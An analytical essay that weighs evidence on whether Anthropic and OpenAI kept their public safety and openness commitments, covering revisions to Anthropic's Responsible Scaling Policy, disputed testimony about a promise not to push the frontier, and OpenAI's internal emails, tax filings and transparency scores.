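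Karnofsky writes that people had understood the requirement in two ways. Some thought it meant preventing even skilled employees with authorised access to a model's weights from stealing them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met this lower standard. If so, the edit settled the ambiguity in favour of the reading that the company could satisfy. The date of this edit is the most revealing of the three. The timing has an innocent explanation, since people often notice ambiguities in a rule only when they have to apply it. But a company that had always intended the lower standard could have said so earlier, and wanting to launch on schedule would have been a strong reason to adopt it then.

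Anthropic completed a large funding round in February 2026. That same month, in the week it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it faced a Pentagon deadline to give up limits on how the military could use its models. Someone who knew only these dates might conclude that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to please investors or the government.

The drafting history makes it unlikely that the Pentagon dispute explains the content of the policy. Thomas says that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and that many could see near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. The dispute was also about a different set of rules, and thezvi, who thinks Anthropic broke its promises, gives the company credit for standing its ground there. The deadline might have affected the publication date, but it can't have caused proposals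 that were already a year old.

The funding round is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic needed investors throughout the drafting. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, asked whether the company had used the old commitments to attract investors who cared about safety. Thomas declined to discuss internal fundraising but noted that the company's first large round came well before the RSP. If Ó hÉigeartaigh's suspicion is right, the pledge once helped Anthropic raise money, which complicates the idea that the company dropped it for the sake of investors.

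Anthropic described the RSP as "a public commitment" in version 2.2, three months after Karnofsky had begun pushing to replace it. For about a year, outsiders were relying on a pledge that the person working on it most closely wanted to remove. According to thezvi, the board approved the changes only "very recently". Anthropic could not have announced a revision that its board might reject, but it could have said that the pledge was under review, or at least described it in less definite terms.

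The date when Anthropic might cross its next thresholds is more relevant. Karnofsky reports that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of doing so within two years. Anthropic therefore removed the pledge before it had hurt the business, but when the company could already see that harm coming. That timing fits a commercial motive as well as an honest one.

### Has the pledge returned?

Political interest in slowing AI grew from July 2026, and by the autumn Amodei was also arguing for a more measured pace. If Anthropic dropped the pledge partly because such interest was lacking, the renewed interest should count in favour of restoring a similar pledge.

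The policy documents show no restoration of the pledge up to the start of that period. Anthropic revised the policy four times in less than five months, starting with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) in April and reaching version 3.4 on 8 July. Version 3.4 still keeps the company's recommendations for the industry in a separate section and its commitments related to competitors in an appendix. But none of these versions could reflect events later in the summer. They mainly show that Anthropic can now revise its policy quickly, so the year it took to produce version 3.0 would be a poor excuse for a long delay in tightening it.

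Anthropic's conduct since then offers only partial evidence. In October, it reported reaching its roadmap goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, but it had set that goal when the politics were less favourable. It also paused a release in November, but this was a single decision rather than a standing pledge.

The result also depends on whose reasons one tests. The official announcement lists slow government action among three main problems, so a lasting change in politics should lead Anthropic at least to reconsider. Karnofsky says his main reason was the old policy's bad design, which better politics wouldn't fix. No one has shown that tests of AI models have become less ambiguous, either. Anthropic can therefore decline to restore the old pledge without contradicting itself.

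A realistic chance of joint action would be harder for Anthropic to ignore. Karnofsky writes that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown "looked like an alternative". If the leading companies came close to such an agreement and Anthropic still refused to bind itself, the argument about competitors would look much more like a rationalization.

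### Three readings of the record

Those who believe Anthropic updated strategically can point out that the main argument changed little. Karnofsky had written about escape clauses before he joined the company, and he pushed for the revision long before the old rule would have stopped a launch. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish reports on the risks of its internal models, which give critics new material to examine. Even Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right, although he wants Anthropic held to account for the promise. GovAI's reviewers were rather negative at first but became more positive as they studied the details.

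The case for calling Anthropic's reasons a commercial rationalization is that most of them were old and the company acted on them when the pledge was about to become expensive. Competitors had not yet created the situation it feared. Anthropic could have kept the version 2 clause or let someone else decide on thresholds, but it chose an option that left it freer than either. Kaplan told TIME that by stopping, Anthropic would "most likely lose relevance as an innovator", a worry consistent with both safety and commercial motives. Karnofsky says he wants as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". He thinks this approach reduces risk more in the end, because overly costly demands provoke a backlash. He may be right, but his approach also means that business costs were part of the reasoning from the start.

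If Anthropic's mission drifted, the evidence would be in how its escape clauses changed. In 2023, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in something like an extreme emergency. A year later, it could do so if an ordinary competitor crossed a threshold, and by 2026 it no longer had to wait for that. Each change had a respectable argument behind it and could have been made without anyone deciding that safety mattered less. But a company learning how competitive its industry is would make the same changes, and three versions in 29 months are little evidence of a change in goals.

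The record shows most clearly that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself more firmly than it had, as Karnofsky and Thomas both accept, and that it benefited from their trust. The evidence about motive is more mixed. It supports Karnofsky's claim that he acted on a view he had long held, and it shows that most of the company's stated reasons were not new in 2026. But Karnofsky could only propose the change, and outsiders know much less about what persuaded the board to approve it.

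## Testimony about Anthropic and the capability frontier

People who criticize Anthropic for withdrawing its pledge to pause can quote the policy that contained it. An older complaint is that the company promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. The evidence for this is mostly what people remember hearing, because nobody has produced such a promise in writing.

The argument became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and described its largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". In the online discussion *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, several people expressed surprise and said what they had thought the company's plan was. Others gave their accounts later, in the thread *Anthropic AI made the right call* and after Anthropic revised its RSP in 2026.

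### Who heard what

| Witness | What they report | When they heard it | First-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor | Amodei left him believing that Anthropic had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" | Unclear | Yes |
| Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI | Amodei left him believing that Anthropic would release only second-best models | October 2022 | Yes |
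| Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong | Employees told him that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier" | 2022 | Yes, but he doesn't name them |
| Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX and an early investor | He had the same impression as Moskovitz | Unclear | No, a critic of Anthropic reports it |
| An unnamed Anthropic employee | The idea was widespread in 2022 | 2022 | No, a commenter reports it |
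| Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic | He often talked to senior staff before he joined and never heard it from them | Before 2023 | Yes |

Habryka also believes there was a promise. But in an exchange that thezvi quotes, he concedes that the evidence is "largely private" and therefore ambiguous to outsiders.

Moskovitz and Gwern are the most useful witnesses because both spoke to Amodei directly. Moskovitz had also invested in the company and had no obvious reason to embarrass it. His original post is no longer online, so readers depend on copies. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about Anthropic's next major release, accepts his account but adds that what he described was "not a hard public commitment".

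Both men describe something narrower than a promise not to push the frontier. Gwern understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, then wait for a competitor to release something as good before releasing its own. Anthropic could keep this narrower promise while building the most capable model in the world, as long as it didn't sell that model.

Hubinger remembers people at Anthropic saying that they wanted to think carefully about releases and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety. He says it was always extremely clear to him that these were thoughts about strategy, not commitments. The commenter who cited the unnamed employee privately sent Hubinger the exact words, and Hubinger replied that the commenter had described them inaccurately. Neither published the words, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

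Hubinger wasn't present when Amodei spoke to Moskovitz or Gwern, so he can't contradict them, but his account helps in judging whether they misunderstood Amodei. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty people asked Amodei about releases in those years, that he only ever described his current plans, and that one listener in ten mistook a plan for a commitment. Two people would then sincerely report a promise he never made. If most of the twenty remembered a promise, misunderstanding would be a much less plausible explanation. Nobody seems to have systematically asked Anthropic's early contacts what they remember.

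Some critics find it suspicious that the reported misunderstandings would all have favoured Anthropic. But wishful thinking would have produced errors in the same direction, because most of the listeners feared a race to build AI and badly wanted one company to stay out of it. Memory is also a problem, since Gwern described his conversation 17 months after it took place, and only after reading that Moskovitz remembered something similar.

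The testimony best supports a more modest claim, that Anthropic let people go on believing this. One commenter wrote that staff could have spread the idea, known about it and left it alone, or never noticed it. After March 2024 they could no longer have been unaware of it, and three months later the company still hadn't publicly clarified what it had committed to. thezvi, who had the same impression, argues that Anthropic should have known people were making major life decisions because of it.

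Anthropic was more direct in private. A commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports asking the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. That answer applies to 2024 and leaves open whether Anthropic had such a policy in 2022.

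It also weakens some people's defence that Claude 3 didn't really push the frontier. That defence was reasonable, because Anthropic's table compared Opus with the original GPT-4, by then a year old, and a newer version of GPT-4 beat Opus on every test that both had taken. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, *Claude Doesn't Want to Die* gives Opus 50.4% against 35.7% for the original GPT-4, but the newer version had no published score. It was therefore debatable whether the launch "meaningfully" advanced the frontier, but Anthropic itself thought it had.

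### What Anthropic wrote and said at the time

Records from before the dispute are better evidence of what Anthropic intended, because nobody produced them with the dispute in mind.

In a 2022 podcast, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models far bigger than those of other organisations. He wanted to do safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. This supports the view that Anthropic planned to stay slightly behind, though "shouldn't" expresses an opinion rather than a promise. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also quotes Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, as saying that the company wanted to avoid "making things worse", for example by advancing capabilities.

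Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude fits the same plan. In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic said it had since begun deploying the model because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. This is probably the closest written match to what Gwern heard, since Anthropic treated that gap as a reason for or against release. But Anthropic was explaining one past decision and didn't say it would decide the same way again.

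A month later, TechCrunch reported on a deck Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model "10 times more capable than today's most powerful AI". Anthropic also predicted in the deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023).

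The deck supports the view that Anthropic was already racing. In 2024, some people defended the company. Gwern pointed out that a company can be far ahead in private without releasing its best model. Another defender suggested that "anyone" in the deck meant new companies, not OpenAI. A third thought it normal for start-ups to exaggerate to investors.

Gwern's reply reconciles the deck with what he heard, but less easily with the podcast, in which Amodei had talked about building models as well as releasing them. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a model ten times better than the best of early 2023 might only have matched its rivals by the time it was finished. One sceptic also doubted that investors would pay billions for a company that had promised never to sell a better product than its main competitor. If Anthropic exaggerated its ambition to please people who wanted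 it, as the third reply suggests, it might also have exaggerated its restraint to please others.

Another participant proposed a timeline that fits most of this evidence, in which Anthropic did intend to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, but changed its mind in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps because ChatGPT had started a race anyway. Changing course for that reason would be strategic updating on evidence about competitors, since staying behind to avoid starting a race achieves little once the race is under way.

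The first RSP, in September 2023, based Anthropic's release decisions on the harm a model could do rather than on what competitors had already released, so the company no longer had any reason to wait for a competitor to go first. Hubinger describes the strategy from then on as writing safety commitments and then scaling within them. This is a coherent replacement for the earlier plan, but Anthropic didn't present it as one, and some readers took the RSP to mean that the company would scale carefully while still staying at or behind the frontier. Bloom says that when the first assurance lapsed, the RSP became the new reason to trust Anthropic, until the company loosened it too.

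### Leading in order to influence competitors

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei gives a positive reason for being in front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a company can show that a responsible practice is workable, and that competition for staff and customers will then push others to copy it. This is different from the argument for building safe AI before somebody else builds the dangerous kind.

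Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says the leading company has more influence of this kind, though others have some, and admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record over six years validates the strategy.

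This account would count as strategic updating only if it included a change of mind and the evidence that caused it. Amodei instead describes the race to the top as part of the thinking that led him to found Anthropic, and says that the theory "remains the same today". That is hard to reconcile with the company's caution about leading in 2022. It also fits poorly with the March 2023 essay, which Matuschak criticised at the time for not discussing how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. In the Claude 3 announcement, Anthropic called it a "hypothesis" that being at the frontier was the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes, so any real lesson would have to come from what happened after that.

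One could compare the practices that competitors copied while Anthropic was behind with those they copied once it was ahead, to see whether leading increased its influence. The best-known case of its influence is from the earlier period. Anthropic published the RSP when its best model, Claude 2, was clearly weaker than GPT-4. A LessWrong review calls the RSP a likely catalyst for the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote next. Other companies promised similar policies at the Seoul summit, only two months after Claude 3 came out. Governments organised the summit and deserve some of the credit, but to the extent that Anthropic caused other companies to adopt these policies, it did so without having the leading model.

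The later evidence is more mixed. By early 2026, when thezvi thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead, DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks, and Anthropic was about to drop its pledge to pause because it didn't expect competitors to do the same. Amodei has a better example from that autumn, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. An accord between the White House and leading AI companies then advocated similar steps for the industry. If competitors now give evaluators the same access, and people at those companies say they did so because of Anthropic's example, that would be decent evidence for his theory.

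Readers could in principle check his claim about recruits too, if he listed the practices and the dates on which other companies adopted them. In the essay he calls the practice "X" and names no company, so for now readers have only his word, and he is hardly a neutral witness. A company can also be interested in a practice without adopting it.

Any influence on safety has to outweigh the acceleration. The opening post of the thread *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that strong competitors to OpenAI slow the field, because investors who can't tell who will win split their money among several companies. This holds only if total investment is roughly fixed. In spring 2023 Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. According to Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026), it raised more than 200 times as much three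 years later. Anthropic didn't cause all of this growth, but investors were not dividing a fixed sum. Records showing that competitors had brought launches forward in response to Claude would be more direct evidence against Amodei.

### Critics who think nothing changed

Some critics reject the idea that Anthropic drifted, because they think its founders were accelerating AI before the company existed. Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that he argued for scaling language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually.

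This closely resembles the 2022 policy that Gwern describes, which was also to build the strongest models and be slow to release them. Amodei's view of building models seems to have been fairly stable, while his willingness to release them changed. People who think the danger lies in building frontier models will see no drift, because the founders had always built them, but people who think public launches drive the race will see a large change.

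If these critics are right that Anthropic always meant to lead, it may have misled the people it reassured, but it didn't abandon a goal. Its early behaviour doesn't show whether they are right. Claude 1 and Claude 2 both trailed GPT-4, as the reported promise required, but a young company with much less money than OpenAI might have trailed anyway. Holding back the first Claude is better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic had a finished model and chose not to sell it.

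### How far to trust the witnesses

Nearly everyone who has spoken about this has a stake in it. Habryka says that the senior employees who defended Anthropic's commitments are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars, and often billions. That gives them a reason to remember vague conversations as vague. Critics have reputations to protect, and Bloom describes his own reaction as a bitter "I told you so". Statements from people joining a lab need similar care. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith discloses that he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. Even if the staff changed nothing, a writer who expects them to read a post may leave things out.

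Until 2024, some former employees of AI labs were less free to talk than they seemed. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise in writing never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former staff from the agreement. In July, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signatories could disclose them. Former employees disputed that the agreements had been unclear, saying they had explicitly required secrecy.

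Such agreements make silence nearly worthless as evidence. If former employees would say nothing whether or not they had seen a promise broken, their silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Secret agreements are worse, because outsiders don't know to ignore the silence. Silence has been somewhat more informative since 2024, but many former employees still own shares and must keep business information confidential.

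Departures are also weak evidence unless the person leaving explains why. Unhappy people are more likely to leave, so neither those who leave nor those who stay represent the staff as a whole. A company that has hired thousands of people will also lose some safety researchers every year, even if its goals never change.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He also said he had seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. This is first-hand testimony that staff felt pressure, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise. In the letter, he didn't connect his resignation to version 3.0 of the RSP, which appeared about two weeks later.

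NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, quit in September 2026 before his shares had vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Giving up the shares makes it more likely that his warning was sincere. But the warning was about the technology, and someone could believe it and still think Anthropic had kept all its promises.

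## Internal records and OpenAI's retreat from openness

The argument over what Anthropic promised about the frontier depends largely on what people remember. The evidence about OpenAI is better, because Elon Musk's lawsuit led both sides to publish emails and private notes from the company's early years. Outsiders can compare the reasons OpenAI gave for becoming more secretive with what its founders wrote to one another at the time.

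### Ten years of public positions

An AI lab can share its research papers, the details needed to rebuild a model, and the model's weights. OpenAI cut back on sharing these at different times and for different stated reasons.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish | Benefit to everyone, with no need for profit |
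| April 2018 | Warned in its Charter that it expected to publish less | Safety and security |
| February to November 2019 | Released GPT-2 in stages | Possible misuse |
| May and June 2020 | Published a detailed paper on GPT-3 but kept the weights and sold access | Revenue for research, the model's size, control over misuse |
| March 2023 | Withheld GPT-4's size, training data and methods | Competition and safety |
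| August 2025 | Released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Broader access to AI |

From the start, people at OpenAI gave different accounts of how open it would be. Altman told an interviewer at the launch that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. A week or two later Andrej Karpathy, one of the first researchers, said that OpenAI was not obliged to share everything and that its name was in that sense a misnomer.

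The GPT-4 report was the sharpest break from openness because it did not explain how the model was built, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason for the secrecy as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

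Less than two years later, in January 2025, Altman said nearly the opposite, writing that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that anyone could download. That August, OpenAI released two models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2.

Competition could explain both moves. A company with a clear lead gains by hiding its methods, and a company whose rivals give their models away may lose developers if it releases nothing. OpenAI did offer a safety argument for the release. It had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold. Outside researchers can repeat that test because they have the weights. But OpenAI kept its best models closed, so it gave up little of its lead with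 the release.

### What the founders wrote about sharing

The founders privately treated openness as conditional before OpenAI existed. In June 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

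Sutskever wrote the best-known email on 2 January 2016, 22 days after OpenAI announced its founding. He was replying to a message Musk had received and forwarded, which said that open-sourcing AI might be very dangerous. Internal Tech Emails identifies its sender as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, OpenAI's main competitor. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk answered "Yup".

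OpenAI (2024) released this email on 5 March 2024, days after Musk first sued, to show that he had known and agreed. In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation with an ellipsis after "science". Sutskever had added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* printed the whole sentence.

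The missing words matter because they give a self-interested reason for the openness. Other emails suggest the same motive. In November 2015, Brockman wanted the founding announcement to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote in December that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". These two emails became public through court filings in Musk's case. They reflect badly on Musk, who was helping to write the promise he later accused OpenAI of breaking.

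OpenAI's founders had practical reasons to be open when they needed researchers and had nothing to sell, and they expected to become less open well before they had a product to protect. It is therefore too simple to say that OpenAI began with pure ideals that commerce gradually weakened. The January email is also good evidence against the theory that OpenAI invented its safety argument for secrecy after it began making money.

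The same email makes it harder to believe that OpenAI later became secretive because of what it had learned from experience. When Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI had been wrong, he seemed to have changed his mind, but seven years earlier he already thought that sharing should end at some point. He may have meant that OpenAI had gone on sharing for too long, in which case he had changed his mind only about the timing.

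OpenAI partly disclosed this view. In March 2016, a fact-checker from Wired asked whether it was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer, and Musk approved it. Brockman wrote that giving away research seemed best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. His answer was close to what Sutskever had written in private, but it left out the part about recruitment.

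OpenAI's leaders also heard a competitive argument against openness years before they used it in public. On 31 January 2018, Karpathy, who by then worked for Musk at Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google on its current funding. He added that continuing to do research in the open might be making things worse and helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman the next day and called it "exactly right". Two months later, Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, which gave only safety and security as reasons why OpenAI expected to publish less.

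This looks suspicious, but the emails don't show that Karpathy's point persuaded anyone at OpenAI. About an hour before Karpathy wrote, Brockman had sent Musk his own plan. He wanted OpenAI to keep "the moral high ground", partly by providing public goods to researchers and keeping other labs open through its example. The founders had also privately discussed the security reason that the Charter later gave. In July 2017, Musk warned that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and Brockman agreed completely.

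### Whether GPT-2 justified the later secrecy

GPT-2 is the one case in which OpenAI predicted particular harms, held a model back because of them and then reported what happened. In February 2019, OpenAI warned that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It first released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

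OpenAI described its findings in a follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, and in the announcement of the final release. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so the final increase in size added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company thought was too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

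Here OpenAI behaved as an honest lab should. It named the harms in advance, relaxed its restriction when they didn't appear, and published results that others could criticise. But Altman later called the concern misplaced, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supported. Nine months is a short time, people who misuse a model rarely announce it, and the staged release may have prevented some harm. It couldn't have done so for long, though, because two graduate students at Brown University had built and released their own copy of the full model by August.

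If anything, the GPT-2 results favoured openness, so they can't justify the secrecy about GPT-4. OpenAI needed evidence about more capable models, and it had some from testers who found that early versions of GPT-4 would give dangerous advice, for example on making harmful chemicals. This is a good reason to keep the weights private and put filters between the model and its users, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of parameters, which would help a rival company far more than a criminal.

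A lab worried about a race might still want to slow its rivals down for safety's sake, and secrecy would then serve its mission and its business equally well. OpenAI could have helped outsiders judge its motives by stating which details it withheld for safety and which for competition, but it gave both reasons for the whole list. It did say it planned to show further details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

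### Brockman's notes on the non-profit

The private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are about a different promise, that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they needed far more computing power. Sutskever wrote in a July email that OpenAI should go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that it could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI published the email in December 2024 to support its claim that research results had convinced the founders they needed more capital. Publishing it served OpenAI's interests, but Sutskever wrote it seven years before the lawsuit, and Musk agreed with him about the cost.

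The founders then negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company, which they often called a "b-corp". The talks collapsed in September, when Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. The next day Altman told him, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with that structure.

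Brockman was less certain in his notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained through the lawsuit. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in September, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", adding that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the November notes in January 2026, when she refused to dismiss the main claims before trial. She wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive" (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence*, 2026). She ruled that a jury could reasonably take this view, but she did not adopt it herself.

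OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published on 16 January, prints longer extracts beside the lines Musk's lawyers had chosen. Some of the added context helps OpenAI. The company says Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit on his terms and that they never agreed. On this reading, Brockman was refusing to make a promise he might break, which fits his words "don't wanna say that we're committed".

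Another line is harder for OpenAI to explain. Brockman predicted that Musk could "correctly" say the others had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers ended their quotation there, but Brockman had added "just without him". That addition weakens the charge that Brockman was hiding a betrayal of the non-profit ideal, since Musk had wanted a for-profit too. But Brockman still admitted that Musk could fairly complain of dishonesty.

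OpenAI also chose its extracts, leaving a gap in the middle of the November entry and omitting the question about $1 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put that question to Brockman at the trial and asked why he had not donated most of his gains to OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

Someone who wonders how to make a billion dollars may still choose a company's structure for other reasons. An email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, which he and Brockman both signed, is better evidence of motive. They admitted that they had let the prospect of making money within a few years "drive our decisions". They said they had failed to object when Musk sought control over the future company, and so perhaps over AGI, because they were satisfied with their expected shares.

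The email is unusually direct evidence that money had influenced the founders' judgement on a question central to their mission. But they noticed this and raised their objection even though they knew it might end the deal, which it did. The email therefore counts against claiming either that they were immune to money or that they cared about nothing else. It can't show whether they were equally alert later, when the sums were much larger.

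### What the court did and did not decide

The trial ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed and threw out the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

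Musk had claimed that OpenAI breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donations for the purpose the donor intended, and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for the first claim and two for the second. Any harm had to occur after the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists as August 2021 for one claim and August 2022 for the other. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, and OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier.

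The jurors evidently thought that Musk, a well-connected donor, could have seen the change years before he sued. They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Musk's own conduct should bar his claims, as OpenAI argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The judge had earlier refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, calling it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

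A ruling on the merits would not have settled whether the change was justified either. OpenAI could lawfully have abandoned its ideals for money if Musk had attached no binding conditions to his $38 million, and it could have broken the law for the good of its mission if he had. Axios also reported that the judge ruled AI catastrophe and extinction outside the scope of the case, although it is hard to judge whether OpenAI needed its billions for safety's sake without considering those risks.

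### Tax filings and transparency scores

Two public sources let readers check OpenAI's openness without relying on either side's lawyers. The first is the mission statement in the tax return that OpenAI's non-profit files each year. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the wording across the returns for 2016 to 2024. He notes that the statement has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation deserves its tax exemption.

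In its filing for 2016, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It dropped this statement from its filing for 2018, the year it said in its Charter that it expected to publish fewer papers. But OpenAI would have submitted that filing only in 2019, the year it also announced its for-profit arm, so the filing doesn't show whether OpenAI dropped the statement before or after the announcement.

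The deletion of the word "safely" attracted more attention. Willison's comparison shows that OpenAI added the word in the filing for 2022, kept it for 2023 and deleted it for 2024, although Fortune (2026) reported that every earlier filing had included it. The same edit also removed the older references to safe AI. Outsiders learned of the edit late because the filing for 2024 came out only in November 2025.

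The second source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. It awards companies up to 100 points, one for each item they disclose adequately. The items cover how a company built its main model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37.

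| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |

The scores for different years aren't strictly comparable. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 companies could submit reports containing new disclosures, which raised many scores, and in 2025 the researchers rewrote the list of items. Ranks are therefore safer than scores for comparing years. Among the six companies in all three editions (the five above and AI21 Labs), OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

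OpenAI scored low even though it cooperated by submitting its own report in 2025, which usually helps. The researchers had to collect Anthropic's information themselves, yet Anthropic had disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI disclosed, and more.

The index measures disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show how careful it is. The score is also a poor guide to how many research papers a company publishes. But individual items can help test why a lab withholds information. Several, such as the water used in training or the pay and protections of the people who produce training data, would be of no obvious use to someone planning an attack. A lab that became secretive only for safety would have no reason to withhold these, but one that feared competitors, lawsuits or bad publicity might.

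### What the files leave out

The private record contains much less about publication policy than about who would control OpenAI. The compilation has no emails between March 2019 and October 2022, and none is about the staged release of GPT-2 or the decision to withhold details of GPT-4. Outsiders can read what Sutskever thought about sharing in 2016, when OpenAI had no product, but not what he and his colleagues wrote once secrecy became valuable.

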